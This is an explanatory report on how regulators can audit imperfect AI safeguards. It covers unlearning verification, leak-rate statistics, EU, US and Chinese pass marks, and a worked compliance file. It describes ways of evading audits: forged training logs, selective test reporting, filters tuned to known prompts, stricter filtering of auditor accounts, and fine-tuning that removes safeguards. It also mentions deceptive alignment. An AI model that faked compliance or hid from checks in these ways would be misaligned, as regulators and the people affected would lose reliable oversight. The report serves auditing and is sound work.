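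Still, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that certificates show only that particular devices were wiped. An organisation that loses track of its equipment cannot use them to show that it wiped everything. The draft also assumes that the organisation knows where its information is, so an organisation could follow it and still miss a copy of a model on a forgotten server.

Some models derived from another model contain none of its files. In distillation, engineers train one model to match the predictions of another. *From Machine Learning to Machine Unlearning* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common technique. Destroying the disk that held the original does not affect the new model, which may have picked up some of what the original learned from unlawful data. Wiping the developer's disks also doesn't remove published weights, because other people keep copies on their own machines.

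The guidelines also work better for deleting whole models than single records. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer wiping a whole device to wiping part of one, since data may have spread to other areas. A company can prepare for partial deletion by encrypting each customer's files with a different key. That doesn't work for one person's data in a model's weights, because the weights have no separate entry for that person to encrypt.

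### Did the developer run the procedure?

If the developer keeps the model and claims to have removed one page from it, an auditor has to examine what the engineers did. The auditor can start with data lineage, the records of which datasets and earlier models went into each model. With these, the auditor can trace the woman's page to every dataset that included it, then to every model trained on those datasets or on the outputs of such models. But lineage contains only what somebody chose to record, so the auditor also needs a way to test it.

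One possible check uses a proof-of-learning log, which Thudi and colleagues describe. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, together with the batches of data and the settings. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next step with the listed batch, and checks that the result nearly matches the next saved set. The match is rarely exact because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

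Researchers designed these logs to expose people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief would have to invent the log of a whole training run, but a developer that falsely claims to have removed a page already has a genuine log and needs to falsify only the steps in which the page appeared.

Thudi and colleagues forged a training log for a small model that recognizes handwritten digits by swapping in substitute batches. With batches of 1,000 records, the distance between the resulting weights and the true ones was about a millionth. Larger batches made forgery easier because no single record has much effect on a large average. They concluded that neither a log nor the final weights can prove unlearning on their own, and that the only claim a developer can make under outside scrutiny is that it used a particular algorithm. Even a developer that uses certified removal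 has to show that it ran the certified method.

Later work makes forgery look harder. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest training steps vary when repeated, in several kinds of model trained on tables, images and text. Existing forgeries missed the true result by much more than this variation, often by several orders of magnitude. A verifier who repeats the steps and allows only for normal hardware noise would easily catch them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved for several types of model that records able to imitate a given record's effect are extremely rare. A forger would need strange data that an auditor could notice, so false claims of unlearning are detectable in principle.

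Both replies help only an auditor who examines the right steps. Suppose a training run had 100,000 steps and the woman's page appeared in one of them. An auditor who repeats 1,000 steps chosen at random has a 1% chance of including the forged one. To do better, the auditor must know which step used the page, and the developer controls that information.

The developer could deposit a hash of its log with a third party during training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered, so the developer couldn't replace the log later without detection. Thudi and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a developer can present a forged log as the record of a new training run. A hash of the old weights would catch a developer that had left the model unchanged, since honest retraining produces different weights. But a developer could change the hash by training the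 old model a little further.

Thudi and colleagues see more promise in verifiable computation, in which the developer proves mathematically that a calculation used particular data. The auditor would still need rules about where the data came from, since a developer could give a valid proof of a training step that used a forged batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, and includes a defence against forged batches. Such proofs could address a developer's objection that an audit would expose its data or weights. Thudi and colleagues expected that checking verified training would take too much computation for an ordinary user, so a regulator or a specialist would probably have to do it.

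### Is the influence gone?

An auditor can also test the model itself. Membership inference relies on a model usually predicting text it was trained on better than similar unseen text. The auditor measures the model's loss on the woman's page and on comparable pages that were not in the training data. An unusually low loss on her page suggests that the model learned from it. The test is usually scored by the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record.

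According to Yang and colleagues, researchers typically run the test before and after unlearning, and treat the unlearning as verifiable if the results for the deleted records differ significantly. This is a weak standard for erasure, because a fall in the score from 0.9 to 0.7 may be significant even though a model retrained without the records might score 0.5. An auditor of a large model will rarely have a retrained one to compare it with, so the result depends on choosing good comparison pages, as Gulati and Wunder's misleading score of 0.257 showed.

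Other tests have narrower uses. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) warns that accuracy is an unreliable sign of removal, because a model may still do well on records it has unlearned. Model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data from a model, recovers only what a whole class of records looks like, so it cannot show whether one person's record is gone.

A regulator could also plant marked records before training, ask the developer to delete them, and check whether the model still reacts to the mark. This could test the developer's deletion process in general, but it can't help the woman, whose page is already in the model.

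Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, cite evidence that the same model can pass one verification test and fail another, so a developer could publish only the favorable result. They also warn that a dishonest developer can make verification tests confirm a removal that never happened.

Extraction tests come closest to measuring the harm the woman complained of. The tester gives the model the words that preceded her number on the web page, or questions a stranger might ask, and counts how often the model gives the number. One correct answer shows that the model can reveal it, although the model may have guessed. If the number never appears, the strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts the tester tried and how they were chosen.

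### How much a clean test proves

Suppose each prompt has the same chance p of producing the number, and the prompts are independent of one another. The chance that n prompts in a row produce nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that still fits a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

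The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the test would have found at least one leak more than 95% of the time.

| Prompts with no leak | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in 10 million similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

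A test of 3,000 prompts with no leaks cannot distinguish a model that never leaks from one that leaks once in 1,000 queries. To support a claim of at most one leak in 10,000 queries, a developer needs about 30,000 prompts with no leaks. If one of n prompts produces a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 4.7/n.

The calculation is valid only if the prompts are independent. Three thousand rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one test. The calculation is also invalid if the developer adjusts its filter after every failure and then reports no failures on the same prompts, because the filter may work only on those. The auditor should therefore write new prompts and keep them from the developer until the test.

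Even a perfectly run test covers only queries like the ones in the sample, so it doesn't measure the risk from a determined attacker. Suppose that one prompt in ten million reliably produces the woman's number. A random test of 3,000 prompts would miss it 99.97% of the time. An attacker, however, learns from each failure and tries something closer, and anyone who finds the prompt can post it online. The only way to estimate that risk is to have skilled people attack the model, and if they fail, no formula like 3/n gives an upper limit on how likely a leak is.

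### What the auditor is allowed to see

The evidence an auditor can gather depends mostly on access.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public service | How often the number comes out | Whether a filter is hiding a number that the weights still hold |
| Weights | Leaks without the filter; the loss on her page; whether light further training brings the number back | How the developer produced the weights |
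| Weights, logs and training data | Whether her page is missing from the data; whether repeated steps match the log | Whether another copy of the old model exists |
| Storage systems and staff | Whether wiping certificates match the equipment; whether copies remain on the servers | Whether anyone outside the company has a copy |

An auditor who can only query a model cannot check a duty that extends to its weights. Access to the weights helps only if the company is using those weights, so the auditor should compare the answers of the model it was given with those of the public service. A developer could also recognise an auditor's account and apply stricter filters to it, which is a reason to send some queries anonymously.

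Testing also requires someone to keep what the developer is supposed to delete. The tester needs the woman's number to recognise it in an answer, and needs the old model for a before-and-after comparison. An independent auditor could hold both for a limited time, so that the developer has no reason to keep them.

### How often a regulator should check

Audits cost money, and a developer will weigh the risk of being audited against the cost of unlearning properly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The developer chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by the ε of certified removal. A lower ε means more thorough removal but a worse model. The regulator chooses how many tests to run, and if the developer fails any of them, it pays a fine and has to unlearn properly.

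In the model, any testing stops the developer from completely ignoring deletion requests, but additional tests and higher fines bring smaller and smaller improvements. In one simulation, the benefit of raising the fine levelled off once the fine exceeded roughly twice the cost of a single test.

Lin and colleagues also found that when fines are high and there are many deletion requests, a regulator may do better to test less as requests increase further. Deleting more data damages the model more, so the developer unlearns less thoroughly, and careless unlearning is easier to detect. The researchers cite China, which has steep fines and in 2025 reduced how often companies must audit their handling of personal information. One country's policy is weak evidence, since China may have had other reasons for the change.

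These findings assume that the regulator knows technical properties of the model that Lin and colleagues admit are hard to obtain in practice. They also assume that the tests are independent of one another, though tests on the same model will often produce the same errors. The experiments used a digit classifier with 7,850 weights, trained on 1,000 images.

The model also assumes that the regulator's tests are stronger than certified removal allows. At an ε of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 1%, its formula gives a single test a 40% chance of catching the developer. The definition of certified removal, which Lin and colleagues use themselves, caps that chance at 1.65%. Five independent tests would then catch the developer about 8% of the time, compared with 92% under the model's formula. The broad pattern of diminishing returns may still hold after this correction, but a regulator shouldn't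 rely on the paper's figures.

Failing a developer on a single bad test would also fail some developers that complied. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the regulator runs ten, a developer that removed the data perfectly would still fail about 40% of the time. Lin and colleagues leave false alarms out of their main analysis and report that including them doesn't change the main findings. A regulator would still need to allow for false alarms, for instance by repeating a failed test with new comparison records before imposing a fine.

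Fines are also far less certain in practice than in the model, where every detected failure leads to one. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. A developer that knows this will take the threat of a fine much less seriously, however good the tests are.

Lin and colleagues recommend that regulators announce in advance how much testing they will do. In their simulations of a game between a regulator and a developer, announced plans left both better off than secret ones. But the regulator's score includes income from fines, and if it values that income highly enough compared with thorough removal, announcing the plan leads to fewer tests and less thorough unlearning. The person who asked for the deletion is not a player, so an arrangement that benefits both players can leave more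 of her data in the model.

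## How do AI laws and standards set a pass mark for imperfect safeguards?

A test may show that a chatbot gives out a woman's phone number less than once in 10,000 queries, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough. The EU's AI Act uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", which companies, standards bodies and regulators have to turn into criteria they can check. California and New York require the largest AI developers to set and publish their own limits, while China has published pass marks as percentages.

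### Words of degree in the AI Act

The Act's most detailed safety requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must identify the risks, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and control those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. The provider therefore chooses its own numerical pass mark, but it cannot wait for the test result and then set the mark just below it.

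Article 10 covers the data used to train and test the system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which no large data set is. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible", which turned an obligation of result into something close to an obligation of means. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, so an employer can see, for example, that a hiring program wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants before deciding whether to buy it.

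For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and no independent body checks it beforehand. Authorities can inspect it once it is on the market. The program may therefore turn down thousands of people before anyone outside the provider judges whether 6% is acceptable.

None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the date that applies to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities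 must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore start selling a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without ever meeting Article 9.

Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of an image generator with a lawful purpose breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

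The recitals, which explain the law but are not binding in the way its articles are, describe what "adequate" means. The measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider whose filter lets through one attempt in 100,000 would cite "sufficiently reduce" from the recital, while an authority could cite "reliably prevent" from the article. Publishing a model's weights makes the question harder, because researchers have undone safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training. The new paragraphs don't define "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether such light training counts. If it doesn't, the provider is responsible for safeguards that almost any skilled user can remove.

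The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that build chatbots on their own general-purpose models. Under the amendments, it can close a case by accepting a company's commitments and making them binding. It publishes the decision, and can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company gave incomplete or misleading information. A developer that cannot fully comply could offer a filter now and a cleaner model later, and face fines if it didn't deliver. But the AI Office must reject commitments that cannot ensure effective compliance, so it would have to decide how imperfect compliance can be and still count as effective.

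### What a harmonised standard adds

The Commission has asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general words into technical requirements, which their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity: authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. This considerably helps a provider whose safeguards are imperfect, because it no longer has to defend its own choice of threshold.

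The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which concerns a company's procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. An auditor can use the standard to check that a provider has a process for setting error limits and that managers follow it, but a company with excellent procedures can still choose a limit that is too lax.

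The standards most relevant to the Act's words of degree are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which should help providers apply Article 9, went to national members for comment as a draft in May. So did a standard on cybersecurity, one of the three qualities in Article 15. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, lists January 2027 as the planned publication date and describes the standard's purpose as providing objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. If the final text provides such criteria, it will come closer than the Act to setting a pass mark for imperfect safeguards.

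To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard can skip its final formal vote if the comment round goes well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. Comments from that round then go into the next version, so if a national member points out that a test is too easy to pass, providers could benefit from the easy test until the committee revises it.

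How much error to accept is partly a political question, and a technical committee may not be the right place to settle it. In a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the complainant had questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the technical committee JTC 21. When legislators write "acceptable" and leave the rest to a committee, the committee decides how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many, and the legislators avoid a public argument about it.

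### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, and there is detailed guidance on it. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' tools), but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers can also point to the type of content, the cost and the state of the art, whereas the GDPR's main duty to erase data does not mention cost.

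The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, starts from the premise that no single marking technique generally meets all four requirements. Companies that sign it therefore have to combine at least two. They must store metadata in the file, digitally signed by the provider so that tampering shows, and embed an imperceptible watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself.

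Metadata and watermarks fail in different ways. A screenshot of a fake photo loses the metadata but probably keeps the watermark. If reposting removes the metadata in 60% of cases and damages the watermark in 10%, both marks would disappear in only 6%, provided the failures are independent. That assumption holds for careless users, but someone who wants to deceive people will try to remove both marks.

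The signatories also promise to make "best efforts" to preserve metadata on content that users put into their systems. They must ban users from deliberately removing it, though for open-source models a note in the documentation is enough. They may not offer or promote tools for stripping marks. The code states that nobody can guarantee compliance by others further along the chain, so a provider does not breach the code just because a user removed a mark.

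Text is the hardest case because a plain passage has no file to carry metadata. For text, the code accepts a watermark alone, but only in passages longer than 200 tokens. In one common method, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves before choosing each word, and slightly favours one half. People who do not know the key pick favoured words about 50% of the time. A watermarked text might contain 60% favoured words, and a detector looks for that excess.

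Under these assumptions, a detector that flags any text above a fixed count would perform as follows.

| Length | Flags a text with at least | Human texts wrongly flagged | Watermarked texts caught | Caught after a rewrite lowers the share to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 120 favoured words | 0.3% | 53% | 9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 550 favoured words | 0.09% | Over 99.9% | 51% |

For the short text, lowering the limit to 110 favoured words would catch 94% of watermarked passages but wrongly flag 9% of human ones. A teacher who used that detector on 300 honest essays would falsely accuse about 27 students. Real systems differ in strength, but they all trade missed texts against false accusations, and a developer has to choose which error to tolerate more.

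The code deals with this mainly by limiting who can use the weaker detectors. Signatories must generally let people check content free of charge, but they may restrict a text detector that could mislead, provided that verified experts with a legitimate need, such as researchers, journalists and authorities, can still use it. The restriction must end once better detectors become the state of the art. In effect, the code tolerates a higher error rate as long as trained people interpret the results.

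The code has separate commitments on the four required qualities and on testing, but there are no recognised benchmarks yet for comparing marking techniques. Until there are, signatories may rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities can review. Without common benchmarks, two providers can both report 98% even if one tested its watermark against light cropping and the other against aggressive editing. A provider that prefers a different technique, or a single one, has to prove with recognised tests that it works at least as well. British safety inspectors apply a similar rule to employers who depart from good practice.

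*EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives the next deadline as 2 February 2027. By then signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for example through a shared detection service, so that people need not try each company's detector in turn. This would also help with testing, because an outsider could run the same edited images through every provider's detector and compare the results.

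The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The recitals to the July amendments confirm that such codes give no presumption of conformity, so a signatory has less protection than it would get from following a harmonised standard, though it still has a good argument that its marking is adequate.

### Frontier developers that set their own limits

For the most capable models, the EU relies on another code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025 for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. The developer writes a framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers, mostly in terms of what the model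 can do, and explains what level of remaining risk it considers acceptable and why. It must include a safety margin, and it may not go ahead with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable.

Suppose a developer requires strong safeguards before it releases any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. It must show through testing that the model gives less help than that, or that the safeguards reduce the risk, with enough margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model. A competitor could set a higher threshold for "substantial" help and release a more dangerous model under the same code. The AI Office can question both frameworks, but the code gives it no common number for comparing them.

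California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses more on whether developers keep their commitments than on the level of risk. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards and how they decide whether those safeguards are adequate. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it does not state how unlikely such an incident must be. Developers must follow their own frameworks and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

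The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could therefore have found a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer had done everything it promised. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the ban with duties close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

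| | EU code for general-purpose AI | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The developer, with a safety margin; the AI Office can review it | The developer | The developer |
| Main evidence | Framework and model reports sent to the AI Office | Published framework and a report for each new model | Published framework |
| Time to report a serious incident | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
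| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A reasonable argument for letting developers choose their own pass mark is that tests for dangerous capabilities change every few months, so a number in a statute would soon be out of date. Publishing the frameworks also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards. But under SB 53, a company with a vague framework may be safer from penalties than one that commits to a precise failure rate and misses it. The law requires the framework to address particular subjects, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for the model.

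### The FTC's objection to state laws

The FTC may treat changing a model's answers to comply with a state law as deceptive. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the agency to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. He argued in the order that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. In 2026 the FTC proposed a statement under which steering outputs to satisfy state laws may deceive consumers, because a user who expects the model's best answer gets one that the developer has altered for a legal reason without telling them.

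Altering an output is not deceptive in itself. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives people if a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A chatbot that openly refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen has not misled the person asking. A policy statement describes how an agency reads the law and cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The objection that altered outputs are deceptive hardly applies to SB 53, whose main duties are to publish, report and keep promises. It is stronger against a lender that silently adjusts credit scores and still advertises them as the model's unaltered prediction. Developers can reduce the risk by telling users what they filter, which regulators assessing imperfect safeguards would want to know anyway.

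### China's percentages

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025; GB/T 45654-2025) has applied to generative AI services for the public since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process for these services. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given competition among Chinese developers.

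The standard lists 31 types of risk. The first group is political, beginning with content that incites people to subvert state power. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations and harm to individuals, including breaches of privacy. A high score therefore partly measures how well a service censors, but the method of setting pass marks is still instructive.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
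|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each test |
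| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The second refusal test prevents a developer from passing the first by having its chatbot refuse everything. The questions the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health, subjects a cautious developer might block altogether.

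The standard is much less forgiving about personal data. The assessor examines at least 4,000 random items of training data. Every item that contains personal information must be covered by the person's consent or another legal ground, and one violation means failure. Even if the assessor finds no violations, the 3/n rule for clean samples implies that up to 0.075% of the data could still break the requirement, which is 750,000 documents out of a billion.

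The rule on sources allows the kind of dilution that the FDA's ban on blending food was meant to prevent. A data supplier can count as a single source. If it combines text from a website where 20% of the content is unacceptable with three times as much clean text, the whole collection is 5% unacceptable and passes. The developer still has to filter all the data before training, which limits the damage.

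### What 90% of 1,000 answers establishes

A service passes the main output test if at least 900 of its 1,000 answers are acceptable. If it scores exactly 900 and the questions are independent random draws, its true rate is probably between 88% and 92%, so the result does not show that the true rate is at least 90%. The chance of passing depends on the true rate.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
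|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test reliably separates a service at 88% from one at 92%, but chance strongly affects the results for services in between. A company with a true rate of 89% would have a 60% chance of passing within five attempts if it could draw new questions each time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, a regulator would have to require about 916 acceptable answers and count every attempt.

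The result also applies only to questions like those in the test. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. These questions are much riskier than what most people type, so a 10% failure rate on the test does not mean that one ordinary conversation in ten goes wrong. But the refusal test allows up to 5% of forbidden questions to get an answer. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

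A single average can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The question bank needs only 20 questions on privacy breaches. If an assessor draws 1,000 of 2,000 questions, about ten will concern privacy. A chatbot that gave out private phone numbers in reply to all ten could still score 99%.

The 90% pass mark counts every failure equally, so a service that failed 100 times on incitement to terrorism would get the same score as one that failed 100 times on mild prejudice, and both could pass. Separate pass marks for each type of risk would prevent this, but they would need larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of privacy questions, an assessor would need to ask about 300 of them without a single failure, 15 times as many as the standard requires in the question bank.

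## What evidence of approximate compliance could an AI safety regulator reasonably demand?

An AI safety regulator will rarely see perfect compliance, so it needs to decide what evidence a developer must provide before it accepts anything less. Together, the statutes, orders and tests covered so far suggest a file of eight items.

### What belongs in the file

The developer should start with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, such as "The model answers questions on this subject no better than a model never trained on it." "We have made the model safe" is too vague. The first claim names a reference for comparison, as certified removal does when it compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. EPA did the same at Pinette's Salvage Yard, where anyone could compare the level it measured with the legal limit. The developer should set its pass mark before the test, as Article 9 of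 the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

A senior officer should sign a statement explaining why the developer cannot comply in full. Ring's chief executive had to swear that deleting a model was technically infeasible, but the order did not define "technically infeasible". A better statement would specify whether no method exists, the available method costs too much, or the developer cannot prove that the method worked. A developer that cites cost should state the amount, weigh it against the risk as British employers must, and list the alternatives it rejected, including withdrawing the model.

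The regulator also needs records of how the developer removed the data. Everalbum's published compliance report covered deletion in one sentence. A useful record would list the data removed, how the developer found it, the procedure's settings, fingerprints of the weights before and after, and every model derived from the old one. Ring had to delete only the models it could reasonably identify, which rewards poor record-keeping. A regulator can reverse that incentive by presuming that any undocumented step did not happen.

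The file should next give the residual failure rate, its uncertainty and the attacker effort the developer assumed. If n random prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n, and the test covers only ordinary users. The file should therefore also state how many hours skilled people spent attacking the model, what tools they had and whether they could alter the weights. It should report each type of risk separately, because a service can reach China's 90% pass mark while failing every question on one risk.

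Compensating measures should address the weaknesses that the tests found. When EPA waives a groundwater standard, it still expects to contain the plume and keep people away from the water. An outsider should also check the main results, which the order against Ring did not require for the deleted models.

The excuse should also have a fixed end date, when the developer has to justify it again using the methods available by then. Superfund's five-year review covers whether a remedy still protects people, and a waiver can outlast the technical problem that justified it.

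Finally, the file should state what happens if the residual proves larger than the developer claimed. The EU's AI Office can reopen a case when the facts change materially, but it then has to work out a response while people may be at risk. The developer could agree in advance to what would trigger a response and what that response would be.

### Two files for the same order

The following case and its figures are invented. A regulator orders a developer called Larch to remove from its chatbot's model the knowledge needed to make a group of highly toxic chemicals. One successful attack with them might kill about 20 people. Larch finds 40,000 documents on the subject in its training data. Retraining without them would take eight months and cost $300 million.

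Larch is already training a replacement model without the documents, and it wants to keep the current one in service until the replacement is ready. In the meantime, it applies an unlearning method and adds a filter. The table shows two files it might submit.

| Item | A file to accept | A file to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On 400 unpublished expert questions, the model scores at most 10 points above a reference model trained without the documents | "We have removed the hazardous knowledge" |
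| Why not in full | Cost and duration of retraining, compared with the harm and with withdrawing the model; the chief executive swears to it | "Full removal is technically infeasible", with no signature |
| Records | The 40,000 documents, the search that found them, the unlearning settings, fingerprints of the weights, three derived models | A one-page summary |
| Residual | Model 31%, reference 29%, guessing 25%; no complete recipe after 1,500 hours of expert attack; further training raises the model to 58% and the reference to 40% | Harmful answers to 0.4% of 50,000 test prompts |
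| Compensating measures | Filter, monitoring of accounts, no release of the weights, no further training by customers | Filter; customers may download and retrain the model |
| Independent check | An outside laboratory writes the questions, picks the attackers and inspects weights and logs | A consultancy reads Larch's summary |
| Review | The excuse ends on 31 December, when the replacement is due | "As technology develops" |
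| Consequence | If the gap exceeds 10 points or anyone obtains a complete recipe, Larch blocks all chemistry answers within a day and withdraws the model within a week | None |

The regulator should refuse the file with the lower failure rate. Suppose only 250 of its 50,000 prompts concerned the chemicals, and the model gave harmful answers to 200 of them. The failure rate on the subject of the order is then 80%, but the other 49,750 prompts dilute it to 0.4%. FDA forbids this kind of blending for contaminated food. The regulator could not detect the dilution because the file doesn't describe the prompts.

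In the file the regulator should accept, the model got 124 of the 400 questions right and the reference got 116, a gap of two percentage points. Chance could move that gap by about six points either way, so the true gap could be as large as eight, which is still below the pass mark. With only 100 questions and the same percentages, the margin would be about 13 points and Larch would fail. Requiring the developer to meet the pass mark at the unfavourable end of the range gives it a reason to test thoroughly.

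Larch could not afford a full-size reference model, so it trained one a hundredth the size for about $3 million. A smaller model probably knows less chemistry than a full-size one would after the same training. If so, the comparison is biased against Larch. A regulator should prefer that to a shortcut that favors the developer, such as testing with questions that neither model could answer.

The same short course of further training raised the reference model's score by 11 points and Larch's by 27, so Larch's model had evidently kept some of the knowledge. Researchers have seen the same thing with most unlearning methods. Larch disclosed the result and, because of it, gives nobody outside the company the weights and doesn't let customers train the model further. The regulator can check whether those two measures are in force.

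Ten chemists and security specialists each worked for about a month to reach the 1,500 hours. Even if successes arrived at a steady rate, finding none in 1,500 hours would be compatible with one success every 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work by one person. Real attackers also learn from one another, so they could succeed sooner. This risk is tolerable here because account monitoring has a good chance of detecting someone who spends three months asking for recipes, and because Larch can switch off the chemistry answers in a day.

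A sceptic could fairly reply that the regulator is still risking lives for about nine months to spare a company $300 million. The regulator has to believe that the remaining risk is small, based on a few hundred questions and one month of attacks. The file gives the regulator a way to find out quickly if that belief is wrong.

### Safety cases

All eight items can be in order and still not justify keeping a model running. Engineers in other dangerous industries connect such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, and proposes that AI regulators use them to assess compliance. A safety case concerns one system, whereas a developer's safety framework describes how the whole company manages risk.

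The main claim in Larch's safety case would be that the chatbot will not help anyone make the chemicals before 31 December. That would rest on smaller claims. One is that strangers cannot get a recipe through the service, which the attack test supports. Another is that nobody can retrain the model to bring the recipe back, which Larch's control of the weights supports. If Larch started letting customers train the model on their own documents in August, every test result in the file would still be true, but the claim about retraining would be false and the argument would fail. A regulator with only the test results might not notice.

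Making an explicit argument that a system is safe enough also helps the developer stress test its reasoning, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on established safety engineering practice to sketch an argument covering two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

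The second hazard is much harder to argue about than Larch's chemicals. Engineers can test an aircraft part until it breaks and know why it broke. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a model behaves as it does, so part of the argument rests on tests and the judgement of the people who ran them. The developer also writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed, so a reviewer should check the evidence it included and look for evidence it left out.

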